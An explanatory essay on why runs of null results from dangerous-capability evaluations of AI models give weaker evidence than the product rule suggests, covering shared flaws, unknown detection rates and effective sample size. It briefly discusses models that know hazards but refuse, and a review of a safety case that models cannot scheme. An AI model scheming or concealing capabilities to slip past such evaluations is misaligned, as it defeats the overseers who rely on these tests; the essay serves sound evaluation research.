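# Why repeated null capability results do not accumulate into strong evidence

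## Null results and the argument that they add up

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or guiding a beginner through growing a virus. AI developers run these tests before they release a new model, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Models often fail these tests, sometimes a whole series of them. People may take a series of failures as proof that the model lacks the capability, reasoning that one failure might be a fluke but ten could not be. This argument can be stated precisely, and it is valid if its premises hold, including the usually unstated premise that the tests would miss a real capability independently of one another.

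### Evaluations, elicitation and null results

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. The primer's biology examples include a study in which non-experts with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. They also include a laboratory trial, with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multistage procedure. This was a null result, which means that the model did not show the capability the testers were looking for.

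Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, divide an evaluation into a task, a tested system, prompts, and a human or machine evaluator that judges the output where no answer key exists. The tested system is the exact version of the model, including any fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), plus the tools and computing budget it may use. A test of hacking skill might put the model in a harness (software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act), point it at a simulated network with a planted weakness, and record whether it gets in before its budget runs out.

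Elicitation is everything testers do to get a model's best performance, including their choice of prompts and tools, any fine-tuning, and the number of attempts and computing budget they allow. CSIS notes that performance varies a good deal with these choices and with the user's expertise. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate at which a model produces harmful output depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is supposed to be attacking what) and the sampling protocol. A change in any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

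A null result has several possible explanations. The model may lack the capability, or it may have the capability but run out of attempts, get a clumsy prompt, or refuse. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, points out that a model may know hazardous facts and still decline to state them. That refusal is a good sign for the safeguards, but it is no evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because a user who gets around the refusal can still get the facts.

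A genuine success, by contrast, shows at once that the model has the capability. This asymmetry is why evaluators are cautious about nulls. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) had already listed the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities among the basic limits of evaluations. Few people would therefore rely much on a single null, but the hope is that many nulls together provide strong evidence that a capability is absent.

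### The accumulation argument

Spelled out, the argument for that hope runs as follows.

1. If the model has the capability, each test would probably reveal it, or at least has a fair chance of doing so.
2. If the model has the capability, the tests miss it independently: one test's miss does not change the probability that another misses.
3. So the probability that every test misses is the product of the separate probabilities, and with enough tests this product becomes tiny.

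A test's miss rate, written *m*, is the probability that it returns a null when the model has the capability. The joint miss rate of a set of tests is the probability that they all return nulls when the model has the capability. Suppose each test has a miss rate of 0.55, so it misses a real capability slightly more often than it detects it. Under the independence premise, two such tests both miss with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. Five all miss with probability of about 0.05, and ten with probability 0.55^10, or about 0.0025.

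The likelihood ratio is the probability of the results if the capability is absent, divided by their probability if it is present. A ratio of 1 means that the results are no evidence either way, and a large ratio favours absence. We assume throughout that a model without the capability always yields a null, so the numerator is 1. The probability of ten nulls if the capability is present is about 0.0025, which gives a ratio of about 395 when calculated from the unrounded value. A person who began with even odds that the model had the capability would now give it about one chance in 400.

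The assumption that models without the capability never pass favors the argument. Kaur derives the general formula for the inverse of the ratio used here. For *n* independent nulls, it is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n, where q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities that the procedure elicits harm from a risky model and from an acceptable one. Setting q₀ to zero leaves the product of the miss rates. If a careless grader instead passed 5% of the attempts by models that lacked the skill, the ratio of 395 would drop to about 236. That weakens the argument without ruining it, and leaving false alarms out keeps the focus on misses.

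The multiplication itself is correct. The probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their probabilities, and it generally falls towards zero as the number of events grows. Poisson set out this rule in his nineteenth-century treatise on court verdicts, *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements* (English translation, 2019).

The argument is attractive because no single test has to be very good. Good tests are expensive, and here ten mediocre ones seem to be enough. With better tests, fewer nulls would be needed. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure elicits harm from a risky model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One null from that procedure carries as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers on a fixed set of prompts that draws harm from the risky model once in a thousand tries and from the acceptable one half as often. It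 is reasonable to want to count nulls, but the 0.55 in the example is an assumed value that someone would have to measure, and the exponent of 10 is legitimate only if the independence premise is true.

### Independence given the capability

The independence premise is weaker than the claim that the test results are unrelated, though the two are easy to confuse. The results should be related, because they are all about the same model. Two doctors who examine a healthy patient will both report finding nothing, and their agreement doesn't suggest that one copied the other.

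The numbers from the example confirm this. Suppose a model has an even chance of having the capability, and two tests have miss rates of 0.55 and independent misses. Before any testing, the probability that the second test returns a null is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55, or 0.775. After the first test returns a null, that probability rises to about 0.84, because the first null makes the capability less likely. The two results are therefore dependent, but this does not weaken the accumulation argument.

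The argument requires the tests to be conditionally independent, given that the model has the capability. Suppose the model does have it and the first test missed it. If the second test's miss rate is still 0.55, multiplying the miss rates is correct. If it is now higher, multiplying understates the joint miss rate. In the medical case, this means assuming that the patient is ill and the first doctor overlooked the illness. The second doctor is then more likely to overlook it too if both are reading the same blurred X-ray.

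The argument requires slightly less than full independence. The joint miss rate equals the first test's miss rate, times the second's given that the first has missed, times the third's given that the first two have missed, and so on. A lemma in *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (2026), a mathematics paper on fair division, uses this to bound the probability of a run of failures. If every trial succeeds with probability at least *p* whatever has happened before it, then *u* trials all fail with probability at most (1 − p)^u, even if later trials depend on earlier ones. For evaluations, this means that the tenth test must still have at least a 45% chance of catching a capability that nine tests have already missed. Whether this condition holds is a more useful question than whether the tests are independent, and I expect most evaluators would hesitate before saying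 yes.

Without a condition like this, the separate miss rates only loosely constrain the probability that all the tests miss. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, gives the example of two failures with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. If nothing is known about how they depend on each other, the probability that both occur can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. The product rule gives 0.02, which is only one value in that range.

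### Bounds that take independence for granted

The same reasoning has a standard statistical form, the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no success, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With a success rate of *p*, all *n* trials fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, *n* trials would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

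Medicine has long used such bounds for complications that have not yet occurred. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that observing zero events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts. For AI evaluation, Srivastava gives exact figures close to those the rule predicts, with 29 clean trials needed for a bound of 0.10, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. These figures hold if the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate.

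For the ten nulls in the example, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 26% on the success rate. This loose bound is consistent with the likelihood ratio of 395, because the accumulation argument assumes that a capable model would succeed 45% of the time, and ten nulls are strong evidence against a rate that high. They are only weak evidence against a 10% success rate, because a model with that rate would fail all ten independent tests about 35% of the time. Kaur finds the same pattern at larger scale. Zero harmful outputs on 520 prompts favour a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but favour 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

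*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, applies this apparatus to dangerous capabilities. It was presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), apparently in a workshop. The paper defines the problem as a one-sided hypothesis test of whether *k* successes in *n* independent trials are enough to conclude that a model's true success rate is below a safety threshold p₀. It derives exact tests and a sequential procedure that stops as soon as the evidence suffices, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply these tools to published data and conclude that several widely cited negative findings rest on too few trials for the policy claims that accompany them. Their analysis assumes that trials are independent, so if the misses in those evaluations tend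 to occur together, the findings are weaker still.

One limitation of such bounds is that they apply only to the rate under one elicitation procedure. More trials of the same kind narrow the estimate for that kind of trial only. Kaur treats separately the question of whether a model could produce a harmful output under any procedure at all, and for that question a null on a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) leaves the likelihood ratio close to 1 if the harm is rare enough, however many prompts the benchmark contains.

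The bounds also don't apply to tasks unlike those in the sample. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask when results on some tasks in a family can support a guarantee about the whole family. The gap between performance on tested and untested tasks is not always small. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can understate, and also overstate, what a model does once deployed, partly because they favour tasks that can be specified precisely.

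The bounds also assume that the *n* trials are independent. If one broken tool in the harness makes 500 trials fail together, the formula still counts 500 independent failures. Nobody can detect this from the record alone, because it shows 500 nulls whether the failures were independent or had one cause.

Whether it is fair to assume the tests are independent therefore depends on what they have in common. Testers often reuse an elicitation method, with the same prompts, harness and budget. They also tend to build tasks to the same design, often from one idea of what the skill looks like in practice. The same evaluators, or evaluators with the same training and habits, commonly write and grade the tests. When the nulls come from several models, those models often belong to one family, meaning they share a base model, training data, training methods or a teacher model whose outputs they learned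 from.

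## How shared causes limit what a run of nulls can show

If all ten tests in the opening example depend on one broken tool, an eleventh test that uses the same tool will also return a null. The product rule cannot account for this. A little more algebra can, and how much the nulls show then depends on whether the shared cause makes the tests unable to detect the capability at all or only makes them all less sensitive by an unknown amount.

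### A flaw that blinds every test

A shared flaw is a single defect that makes every test in a set miss the capability. Write *s* for the probability that the set has such a flaw. If it does, all *n* tests miss for certain. If it doesn't, suppose that each test detects the capability with probability *d*, independently of the others, so that all *n* miss with probability (1 − d)^n. Weighting these two cases by their probabilities gives the joint miss rate:

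s + (1 − s)(1 − d)^n

More tests shrink the term that contains *n* but don't change *s*. The joint miss rate therefore never falls below *s*, and the likelihood ratio, which here is the reciprocal of that rate, never exceeds 1/*s*.

If s = 0.1 and d = 0.5, a single test misses with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. This is the same as in the opening example, so the miss rate of one test can't distinguish the two situations. But the probability that all ten tests miss is now 0.101, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9.9 instead of the product rule's 395. For a hundred tests, the probability is 0.100 and the ratio is 10. Starting from even odds, the chance that the model has the capability is still 9.2% after ten nulls, compared with 0.25% under the product rule, and ninety more nulls would lower it only to 9.1%.

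The accumulation argument works only if the tenth test still has at least a 45% chance of detecting a capability that the first nine missed. If the tests may share a flaw, that chance falls below 1%. When the model has the capability, the probability that the tests share a flaw rises from 10% before testing to 18% after one miss, 47% after three and 98% after nine. The tenth test can detect the capability only in the remaining 2% of cases, and then only half the time.

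More sensitive tests don't raise the ceiling. With d = 0.9, the ratio reaches 9.2 after two nulls instead of seven, but it levels off at the same ceiling. Only a smaller *s* raises it. An *s* of 0.01 allows a ratio of up to 100, and reaching 395 with any number of tests requires an *s* of no more than about 1 in 400. It would be hard to justify a value that low for a harness, a set of prompts and a grading procedure combined.

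*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out a counterpart to the formula in cryptography. Some encryption protocols need large prime numbers, which a program can check for with the Rabin-Miller test. The test always accepts a prime, and each run rejects a composite (non-prime) number with probability at least 0.75. An attacker's most deceptive composite would therefore pass *k* independent runs with probability 4^−k, and 64 runs should reduce that to 2^−128, a level that cryptographers consider acceptable.

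But the computer can fail too. From Google's data on memory errors, Gunn and colleagues estimated a probability, p_f, of 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that, after a month in memory, one particular bit of the program has flipped and the program now accepts every composite. A composite then passes k runs with probability 4^−k(1 − p_f) + p_f, which is the shared-flaw formula with s = p_f and d = 0.75. After 21 runs, the memory fault is the more likely reason for a wrong acceptance. The floor, p_f, is more than 2^80 times the risk implied by the mathematics of the test alone. More runs would not lower p_f, so they recommend error-correcting memory, which would.

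In their other examples, additional agreeing evidence can make the conclusion less probable, which doesn't happen with nulls. Suppose that 1% of police line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from a 50% chance of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty, and after the first three, each additional witness makes guilt *less* probable. This is because witnesses at a fair line-up pick a guilty person only about half the time, so a long unanimous run points to bias, and a biased line-up carries no information about guilt. A model without the capability fails both blind tests and working ones, assuming there are no false alarms. Further nulls may therefore give reason to suspect the tests, but they can't make the capability more probable than it was before.

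If a flawed test can still occasionally detect the capability, the evidence from repeated nulls has no fixed ceiling. It levels off for a long stretch and then grows again. For example, if a flawed test detects the capability 2% of the time instead of never, ten nulls give a likelihood ratio of about 12, and a hundred give 75. Gunn and colleagues describe the same recovery when a contaminated measurement still carries a little information. The recovery is too slow to be much help to someone who can run only ten tests.

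The reasoning behind *s* applies well beyond testing. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that the probability a scientific risk assessment gives for a hazard is conditional on the assessment's main argument being correct. The one chance in 400 is likewise conditional on the tests being able to work at all. Some people objected that this reasoning proves too much, since nobody can strictly rule out that dropping a pencil will cause a disaster. One could similarly object that any set of tests might share some flaw, so nulls never count as evidence.

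I don't think the formula supports that conclusion. A ratio of 10 is real evidence. If there were good reasons to put the probability of the capability at 1% before testing, that ratio would lower it to about 0.1%, which may be low enough for the decision. The ceiling limits how far the nulls can lower the probability, and the starting probability needs its own support.

The ceiling remains even for someone who doubts the whole line of reasoning. A person who is 90% sure that the tests share nothing, and who gives the remaining 10% to *s* = 0.1, has an overall *s* of 0.01 and a ceiling of 100. *Probing the Improbable* similarly argues that even a 90% chance that its own method is flawed should not move an estimate by more than a factor of ten from what the method gives.

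The argument over at least one real evaluation was mostly about *s*, although nobody called it that. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a case that certain AI models were incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally by assigning likelihoods. They found this a useful discipline, but the outputs were not directly useful because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the items of evidence overlapped and were not independent. The main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right skills and whether the results would carry over to deployment. If a suite of tests measures the wrong skill, all of its tests can miss the capability together, and combining their results more precisely won't fix that.

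### Tests that share an unknown detection rate

Many shared causes vary by degree, unlike a shared flaw, which is all or nothing. The prompts used in every test may suit the model well or badly, and the shared computing budget may cover most of what a task needs or hardly any of it. All the tests then have the same detection rate *d*, but nobody knows its value.

Suppose a single random draw fixes *d* for the whole set of tests. Given *d*, the tests miss independently, so all *n* miss with probability (1 − d)^n. The overall probability that all *n* miss is the average of (1 − d)^n over the distribution of *d*. If *d* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this average is the integral of (1 − d)^n from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(n + 1). Ten tests then all miss with probability 1/11, and a hundred with probability 1/101.

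In this case the likelihood ratio has no ceiling, but it grows only in proportion to the number of tests, so doubling it takes about twice as many nulls. If misses were independent at a rate of 0.55, one more null would nearly double it.

The evidence grows slowly because each null counts against the capability but also makes low values of *d* more probable. Suppose the model has the capability. The average value of *d* starts at 1/2, so the first test misses with probability 1/2. If it misses, the average falls to 1/3, because weak tests miss more often than strong ones, and the second test misses with probability 2/3. If that test also misses, the average falls to 1/4, and after nine misses the tenth test has only a 1/11 chance of detection. The probability that all n tests miss is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × n/(n + 1), which equals 1/(n + 1) because each numerator cancels the denominator before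 it. When *d* is very low, a long run of nulls is almost as likely as it would be if the model lacked the capability.

The evidence grows more slowly when more probability lies near d = 0. The Beta(½, ½) distribution has the same average as the uniform one but puts more weight near 0 and 1. It suits someone who thinks the method probably either works very well or hardly works. Under this distribution, ten tests all miss with probability 0.18, and a hundred all miss with probability 0.056. For large *n*, the joint miss rate is close to 1/√(πn), so doubling the likelihood ratio takes four times as many tests.

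Each cell below gives the joint miss rate, followed by the likelihood ratio in brackets.

| Nulls | Independent misses (m = 0.55) | Shared flaw (s = 0.1, d = 0.5) | Unknown *d*, uniform | Unknown *d*, Beta(½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 (1.8) | 0.55 (1.8) | 0.50 (2) | 0.50 (2) |
| 3 | 0.17 (6.0) | 0.21 (4.7) | 0.25 (4) | 0.31 (3.2) |
| 10 | 0.0025 (395) | 0.101 (9.9) | 0.091 (11) | 0.18 (5.7) |
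| 100 | about 10⁻²⁶ (about 10²⁶) | 0.100 (10) | 0.0099 (101) | 0.056 (18) |

After one null, the four columns are almost the same. After three, the product rule doesn't yet look badly wrong, so a tester who has only run two or three tests at a time might never notice a problem. After ten, it overstates the evidence by a factor of 36 to 70.

The dependence comes from the tests having one value of *d* in common, and uncertainty about *d* would not produce it alone. If every test had its own detection rate, from its own separate uniform draw, ten tests would all miss with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, instead of 1 in 11. (Statisticians measure this kind of resemblance within a group of results by the intraclass correlation.)

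### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

Slow growth of this kind appears in data on language models. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed attempts by the Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion parameters) at 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. An earlier research team had collected 10,000 independent attempts per problem and found that average performance improved surprisingly slowly as the number of attempts grew.

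A model that solves a given problem with probability *p* on each attempt fails all *k* attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues found this exponential fall on individual problems. Surprisingly, though, the failure rate averaged over the 128 problems fell roughly as a power of *k*. (Strictly, they fitted the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is nearly equal to the failure rate once failures are rare.) The exponents ranged from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. With an exponent of 0.370, ten times as many attempts reduce the fitted quantity by a little over half.

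The fitted curve for the largest model gives an average success rate of about 1.6% on one attempt. If every problem had that success rate, the chance of a thousand attempts all failing would be about one in 15 million. But the curve implies an average failure rate of about 27% after a thousand attempts and 13% after ten thousand. Some problems have tiny success rates, and they account for nearly all the failures that remain once the model has solved the easier ones.

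Picking a problem at random corresponds to drawing *d*, and attempts at it correspond to tests, so the paper's appendices contain the results above. Success rates that are uniform between 0 and 1 give an average failure rate of 1/(k + 1), and rates that follow a Beta distribution give a power law. More generally, the power law depends only on the density of success rates near p = 0. If that density behaves like C·p^(b−1) there, for positive constants *C* and *b*, then the average failure rate for large *k* is close to C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Conversely, under mild regularity assumptions, a power law in the average failure rate implies a density of this shape near zero. For Beta(½, ½), C is 1/π, b is ½ and Γ(½) is √π, which gives the 1/√(πn) of the previous section.

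Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, derive the same asymptote while studying how to divide a fixed number of attempts among a pool of problems. Their method, Reset-and-Discard, moves on to another problem after each failure and drops problems once the model has solved them. A problem the model has already failed several times is probably hard, so another attempt at it is less likely to succeed than a first attempt at a new one. They prove that switching after every attempt is the best schedule for any spread of difficulty. They also report that exponents below 1 are more common, and with such exponents the expected number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite.

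A power law isn't inevitable, however. Schaeffer and colleagues show that when success rates are uniform over a range that stops short of zero, the failure rate falls exponentially again. Suppose testers could guarantee that *d* was at least 0.2, and considered all values from 0.2 to 0.8 equally likely. The average would still be ½, but ten nulls would give a ratio of about 77 instead of 11, and a hundred would give hundreds of billions. So guaranteeing even a modest minimum for *d* can strengthen the evidence more than a good deal of extra testing.

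The analogy supports the mathematics, but I would not borrow its numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues measured variation across problems with the method held fixed. For a run of nulls, the variation that matters is in how well a shared method brings out a capability, and an exponent of 0.37 on MATH does not estimate that. They also conjecture that the pattern comes partly from benchmark design, because designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty, and partly from selection, because researchers are more interested in power laws than in less tidy results. Neither reason applies in any obvious way to evaluation methods.

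### Which formula fits, and what happens when both do

The proof that a power law implies a particular density near zero assumes that no problem has a success rate of exactly zero. A shared flaw breaks that assumption because it puts probability *s* at a detection rate of *d* = 0. A set of tests can easily have both some chance of such a flaw and an unknown detection rate if the flaw is absent. If *d* is uniform between 0 and 1 when the flaw is absent, the probability that all *n* tests miss is *s* + (1 − *s*)/(*n* + 1).

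For s = 0.1, the joint miss rate again starts at 0.55 for one test. Ten nulls reduce it to 0.18 and give a likelihood ratio of 5.5, which is lower than either cause gives separately. A hundred nulls reduce it to 0.109 and give a ratio of 9.2. The ratio still has a ceiling of 10 but approaches it far more slowly. The two parts of the joint miss rate are equal at eight tests, and beyond that the possible flaw accounts for most of it.

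Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, uses a formula of this mixed form for language models on mathematics and coding tasks. Failure rates vary across problems according to a Beta distribution, with a fitted exponent of about 0.35, and an extra factor caps the success rate a model can reach. A cap of 90% would keep the failure rate from falling below 10%, just as s = 0.1 does. Levi also tries a different explanation, in which the attempts are correlated and so amount to fewer effective trials, and it fits the curves well too. A good fit to the overall curve therefore doesn't show what kind of dependence produced it.

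A record of only nulls gives even less guidance on which description to use, so the choice has to come from knowledge of how the tests work. The shared-flaw formula, with its ceiling, applies if a single fault would turn every result into a null, such as a broken tool, a grader that can't recognise a correct answer, or a model that refuses every task of the kind. If the tests share something that varies by degrees, such as the skill that went into the prompts or the size of the budget, an unknown *d* is the better description. Most sets of tests probably need the mixture.

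Testing skills that models definitely have can help evaluators distinguish a shared flaw from an unknown detection rate, and it also lets them estimate *s*. Suppose they apply one method to many such skills, running several tests for each. A shared flaw would produce two clusters, with some skills never detected and others detected at a similar, fairly high rate. An unknown detection rate would spread the skills out, with detection rates ranging from near zero to near one. On a log-log plot of the share of skills still undetected against the number of tests, the curve for a shared flaw would flatten out, while the curve for an unknown detection rate would follow a power law and approach a sloping straight line.

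A very low success rate looks like zero until the number of tests is large. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, even 10,000 attempts per problem could not resolve success rates much below 1 in 10,000. If an evaluator runs only ten tests and each has a 1% chance of detecting the capability, all ten will miss it about 90% of the time. In a run that short, a method that rarely detects the capability gives nearly the same results as one that never can.

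## Effective sample size and where it misleads

The formula for a shared flaw needs a probability *s*, and the formula for an unknown detection rate needs a whole distribution for *d*. Testers rarely have either. An older statistical method converts *n* dependent results into a smaller number of independent ones, using only the correlation between two results in the same group. The method works well for averages, but it can badly overstate or understate the evidence from a run of nulls, and testers can't estimate the correlation from the run itself.

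### How correlation shrinks a sample

Results often come in groups, such as the results from several prompts written from one template. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in results that is between groups. It is also the correlation between two results from the same group. ρ is 1 when results within each group always agree but the groups differ, and 0 when two results from the same group are no more alike than two from different groups.

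If *n* results each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ appears because each result is correlated with the other n − 1. For groups with an average of m̄ results (not to be confused with the miss rate *m*), the factor is 1 + (m̄ − 1)ρ. Statisticians call this factor the design effect and usually cite Leslie Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965) for it. The effective sample size is the number of results divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent observations whose average would be equally precise.

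Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. Kaur calculates that with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for groups of ten prompts and 3.4 for groups of 25. With groups of 25, the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal size.

If all *n* results belong to one group, the effective size is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows. With ρ = 0.2, ten results are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and a hundred to 4.8, and the effective size stays below five however many results are added.

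*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) finds the same kind of limit in a different problem, where a decision maker receives estimates from several sources with correlated errors. It gives special attention to jointly normal errors. A set of dependent sources then carries as much information as fewer independent ones, and the upper bounds on precision tend to be "remarkably low". The value of each further source can fall quickly, and the total can stay well below the value of perfect information.

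Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, outline Clemen and Winkler's derivation for *J* experts with equal pairwise correlation ρ. Clemen and Winkler calculated the error variance that remains after the decision maker consults all *J*, then solved for the number of independent experts who would leave the same variance. The answer is J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ], which is Kish's formula. A later reply in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), explained geometrically why an additional correlated expert usually adds very little and showed that the formula can break down.

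Broomell and Budescu cite correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. At 0.76, an unlimited number of experts would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones. They also describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its annual advertising pages. The mean correlation was 0.60, so by the formula the thirteen were equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters.

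These figures are right only if the correlations are between the experts' errors rather than their forecasts, since tracking the same facts also makes good forecasters agree.

### Repeated ratings and questions built from shared rules

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much language models repeat themselves. They asked seven open-weight models (anyone can download the parameters), with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether a candidate answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Human annotators had already labelled the 250 candidate answers. Each model judged each candidate answer ten times under each of three prompt conditions, which gave 52,500 judgments.

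On the 150 items where about half the candidate answers were correct, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. Ten ratings of one answer were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. More ratings would not have helped much, because the effective number could not exceed 2 on those items or 3.13 in any setting. At the median correlation, treating the ten ratings as independent would give a standard error about 2.7 times too small.

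Treating ratings as independent also affected conclusions. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard statistical model that estimates a judge's error rates without human labels and assumes that ratings are independent given the correct label. Its 95% interval for the rate of accepting wrong answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings. When they added a parameter for the correlation between ratings, the intervals for that rate and for the share of correct answers contained the human-label values 90% of the time on the balanced items.

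An evaluator who runs one task ten times with one prompt may likewise learn little more than from running it once. But the ratings came from fairly small models doing a harmless checking task, and each correlation was between repeated judgments of the *same* item. A value of ρ from answer checking therefore can't show how correlated misses on two different hacking tasks would be. They might be much less correlated, or just as correlated if both tasks depend on the same broken tool.

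*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reduction in effective sample size for an industrial maintenance benchmark. Engineers had written 118 rules that link sensor conditions to repair actions for equipment such as chillers and boilers. A program split each rule into the separate combinations of conditions that could trigger it, then combined these with question templates and wrong answers from other rules to produce 6,690 multiple-choice questions. Because questions from the same rule resemble each other, the paper estimates an effective sample size of about 130, only slightly more than the number of rules.

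For a model that answers about 74% of questions correctly, the standard error would be about half a percentage point with 6,690 independent questions, but nearly four points with 130. The three best models scored within one point of each other, and rule-level tests could not separate them. Kish's correction is well suited to this problem because the goal is to estimate an average score and the models gave a good mix of right and wrong answers.

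The benchmark shows that the number of items in a test may be a poor measure of how much evidence it provides. A report that a model failed 6,690 tasks would sound overwhelming, but a reader would have to ask how the tasks were made to learn that they came from only 118 starting points. The benchmark doesn't show how correlated the misses would be in a set of tests for a dangerous capability.

### Why effective size is not a count of evidence

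Putting the effective sample size into the product rule can greatly overstate the evidence from repeated nulls. For the shared flaw with s = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the correlation between tests is 1/11, so a hundred tests have an effective size of exactly ten. The product rule then gives a joint miss rate of 0.55^10 and a likelihood ratio of 395, whereas the true ratio is 10.

The same data can have different effective sample sizes for different questions. Noonan (2026) makes this point in *The Exceedance Design Effect* about cutoffs, such as the score that 90% of a population falls below. In one collection of documents, the same roughly 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a cutoff at the median and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile. Kish's formula for tests concerns the variance of their average pass rate, but the evidence in a run of nulls depends on the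 probability that every test fails.

A measure suited to that question is easy to define. If *k* independent tests with miss rate *m* all miss with probability m^k, then the *k* that reproduces a given joint miss rate is

evidential count = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*m*).

The evidential count is the number of independent tests, each with the same miss rate, that would provide the same evidence. In the shared-flaw example, one test misses with probability 0.55 and ten tests all miss with probability 0.101, so the evidential count for ten tests is ln(0.101)/ln(0.55), or 3.84. Their effective sample size is 5.5. As the number of tests grows, the effective sample size approaches 11, while the evidential count approaches only 3.85.

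If all the tests share an unknown detection rate that is uniform between 0 and 1, the effective sample size errs in the other direction and understates the evidence. The correlation between tests is then 1/3, so the effective size can never exceed 3, but a hundred nulls have an evidential count of 6.7.

| Dependence | ρ | Effective size, 10 tests | Evidential count, 10 nulls | Effective size, 100 tests | Evidential count, 100 nulls |
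|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared flaw (s = 0.1, d = 0.5) | 0.09 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 10 | 3.9 |
| Unknown *d*, uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Unknown *d*, Beta(½, ½) | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Unknown *d*, uniform from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.12 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 38 |

The third row uses the lowest correlation that Zhang and Martinez found on their balanced items. Their model assumes that each item's probability of acceptance comes from a Beta distribution, which is the unknown-*d* description applied to ratings. Even at that correlation, nulls continue to add evidence, though very slowly, long after the effective size has levelled off at 2.

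The two measures diverge because the variance of an average depends only on how pairs of results vary together, while the chance that a hundred tests all miss depends almost entirely on how probable it is that *d* is at or near zero. A small chance that *d* is zero hardly changes the correlation between pairs, but it accounts for most of the chance that every test in a long run misses.

For a shared flaw, the correlation is ρ = *sd*/*m*. If *s* is 0.01 and *d* is 0.5, ρ is only 0.0099, which most analysts would treat as zero. The effective size of ten tests is then 9.2, and it approaches 101 as more tests are added. But the evidential count can't exceed 6.7, because the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100.

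Even a precise value of ρ would leave most of the question open. Consider three sets of tests, each with a miss rate of 0.5 and a correlation of 1/3:

- One has a 25% chance of a flaw that blinds every test, and otherwise each test detects the capability with probability 2/3.
- Another has the uniform unknown detection rate.
- The last has a 25% chance that every test is certain to detect the capability, and otherwise each detects it with probability 1/3.

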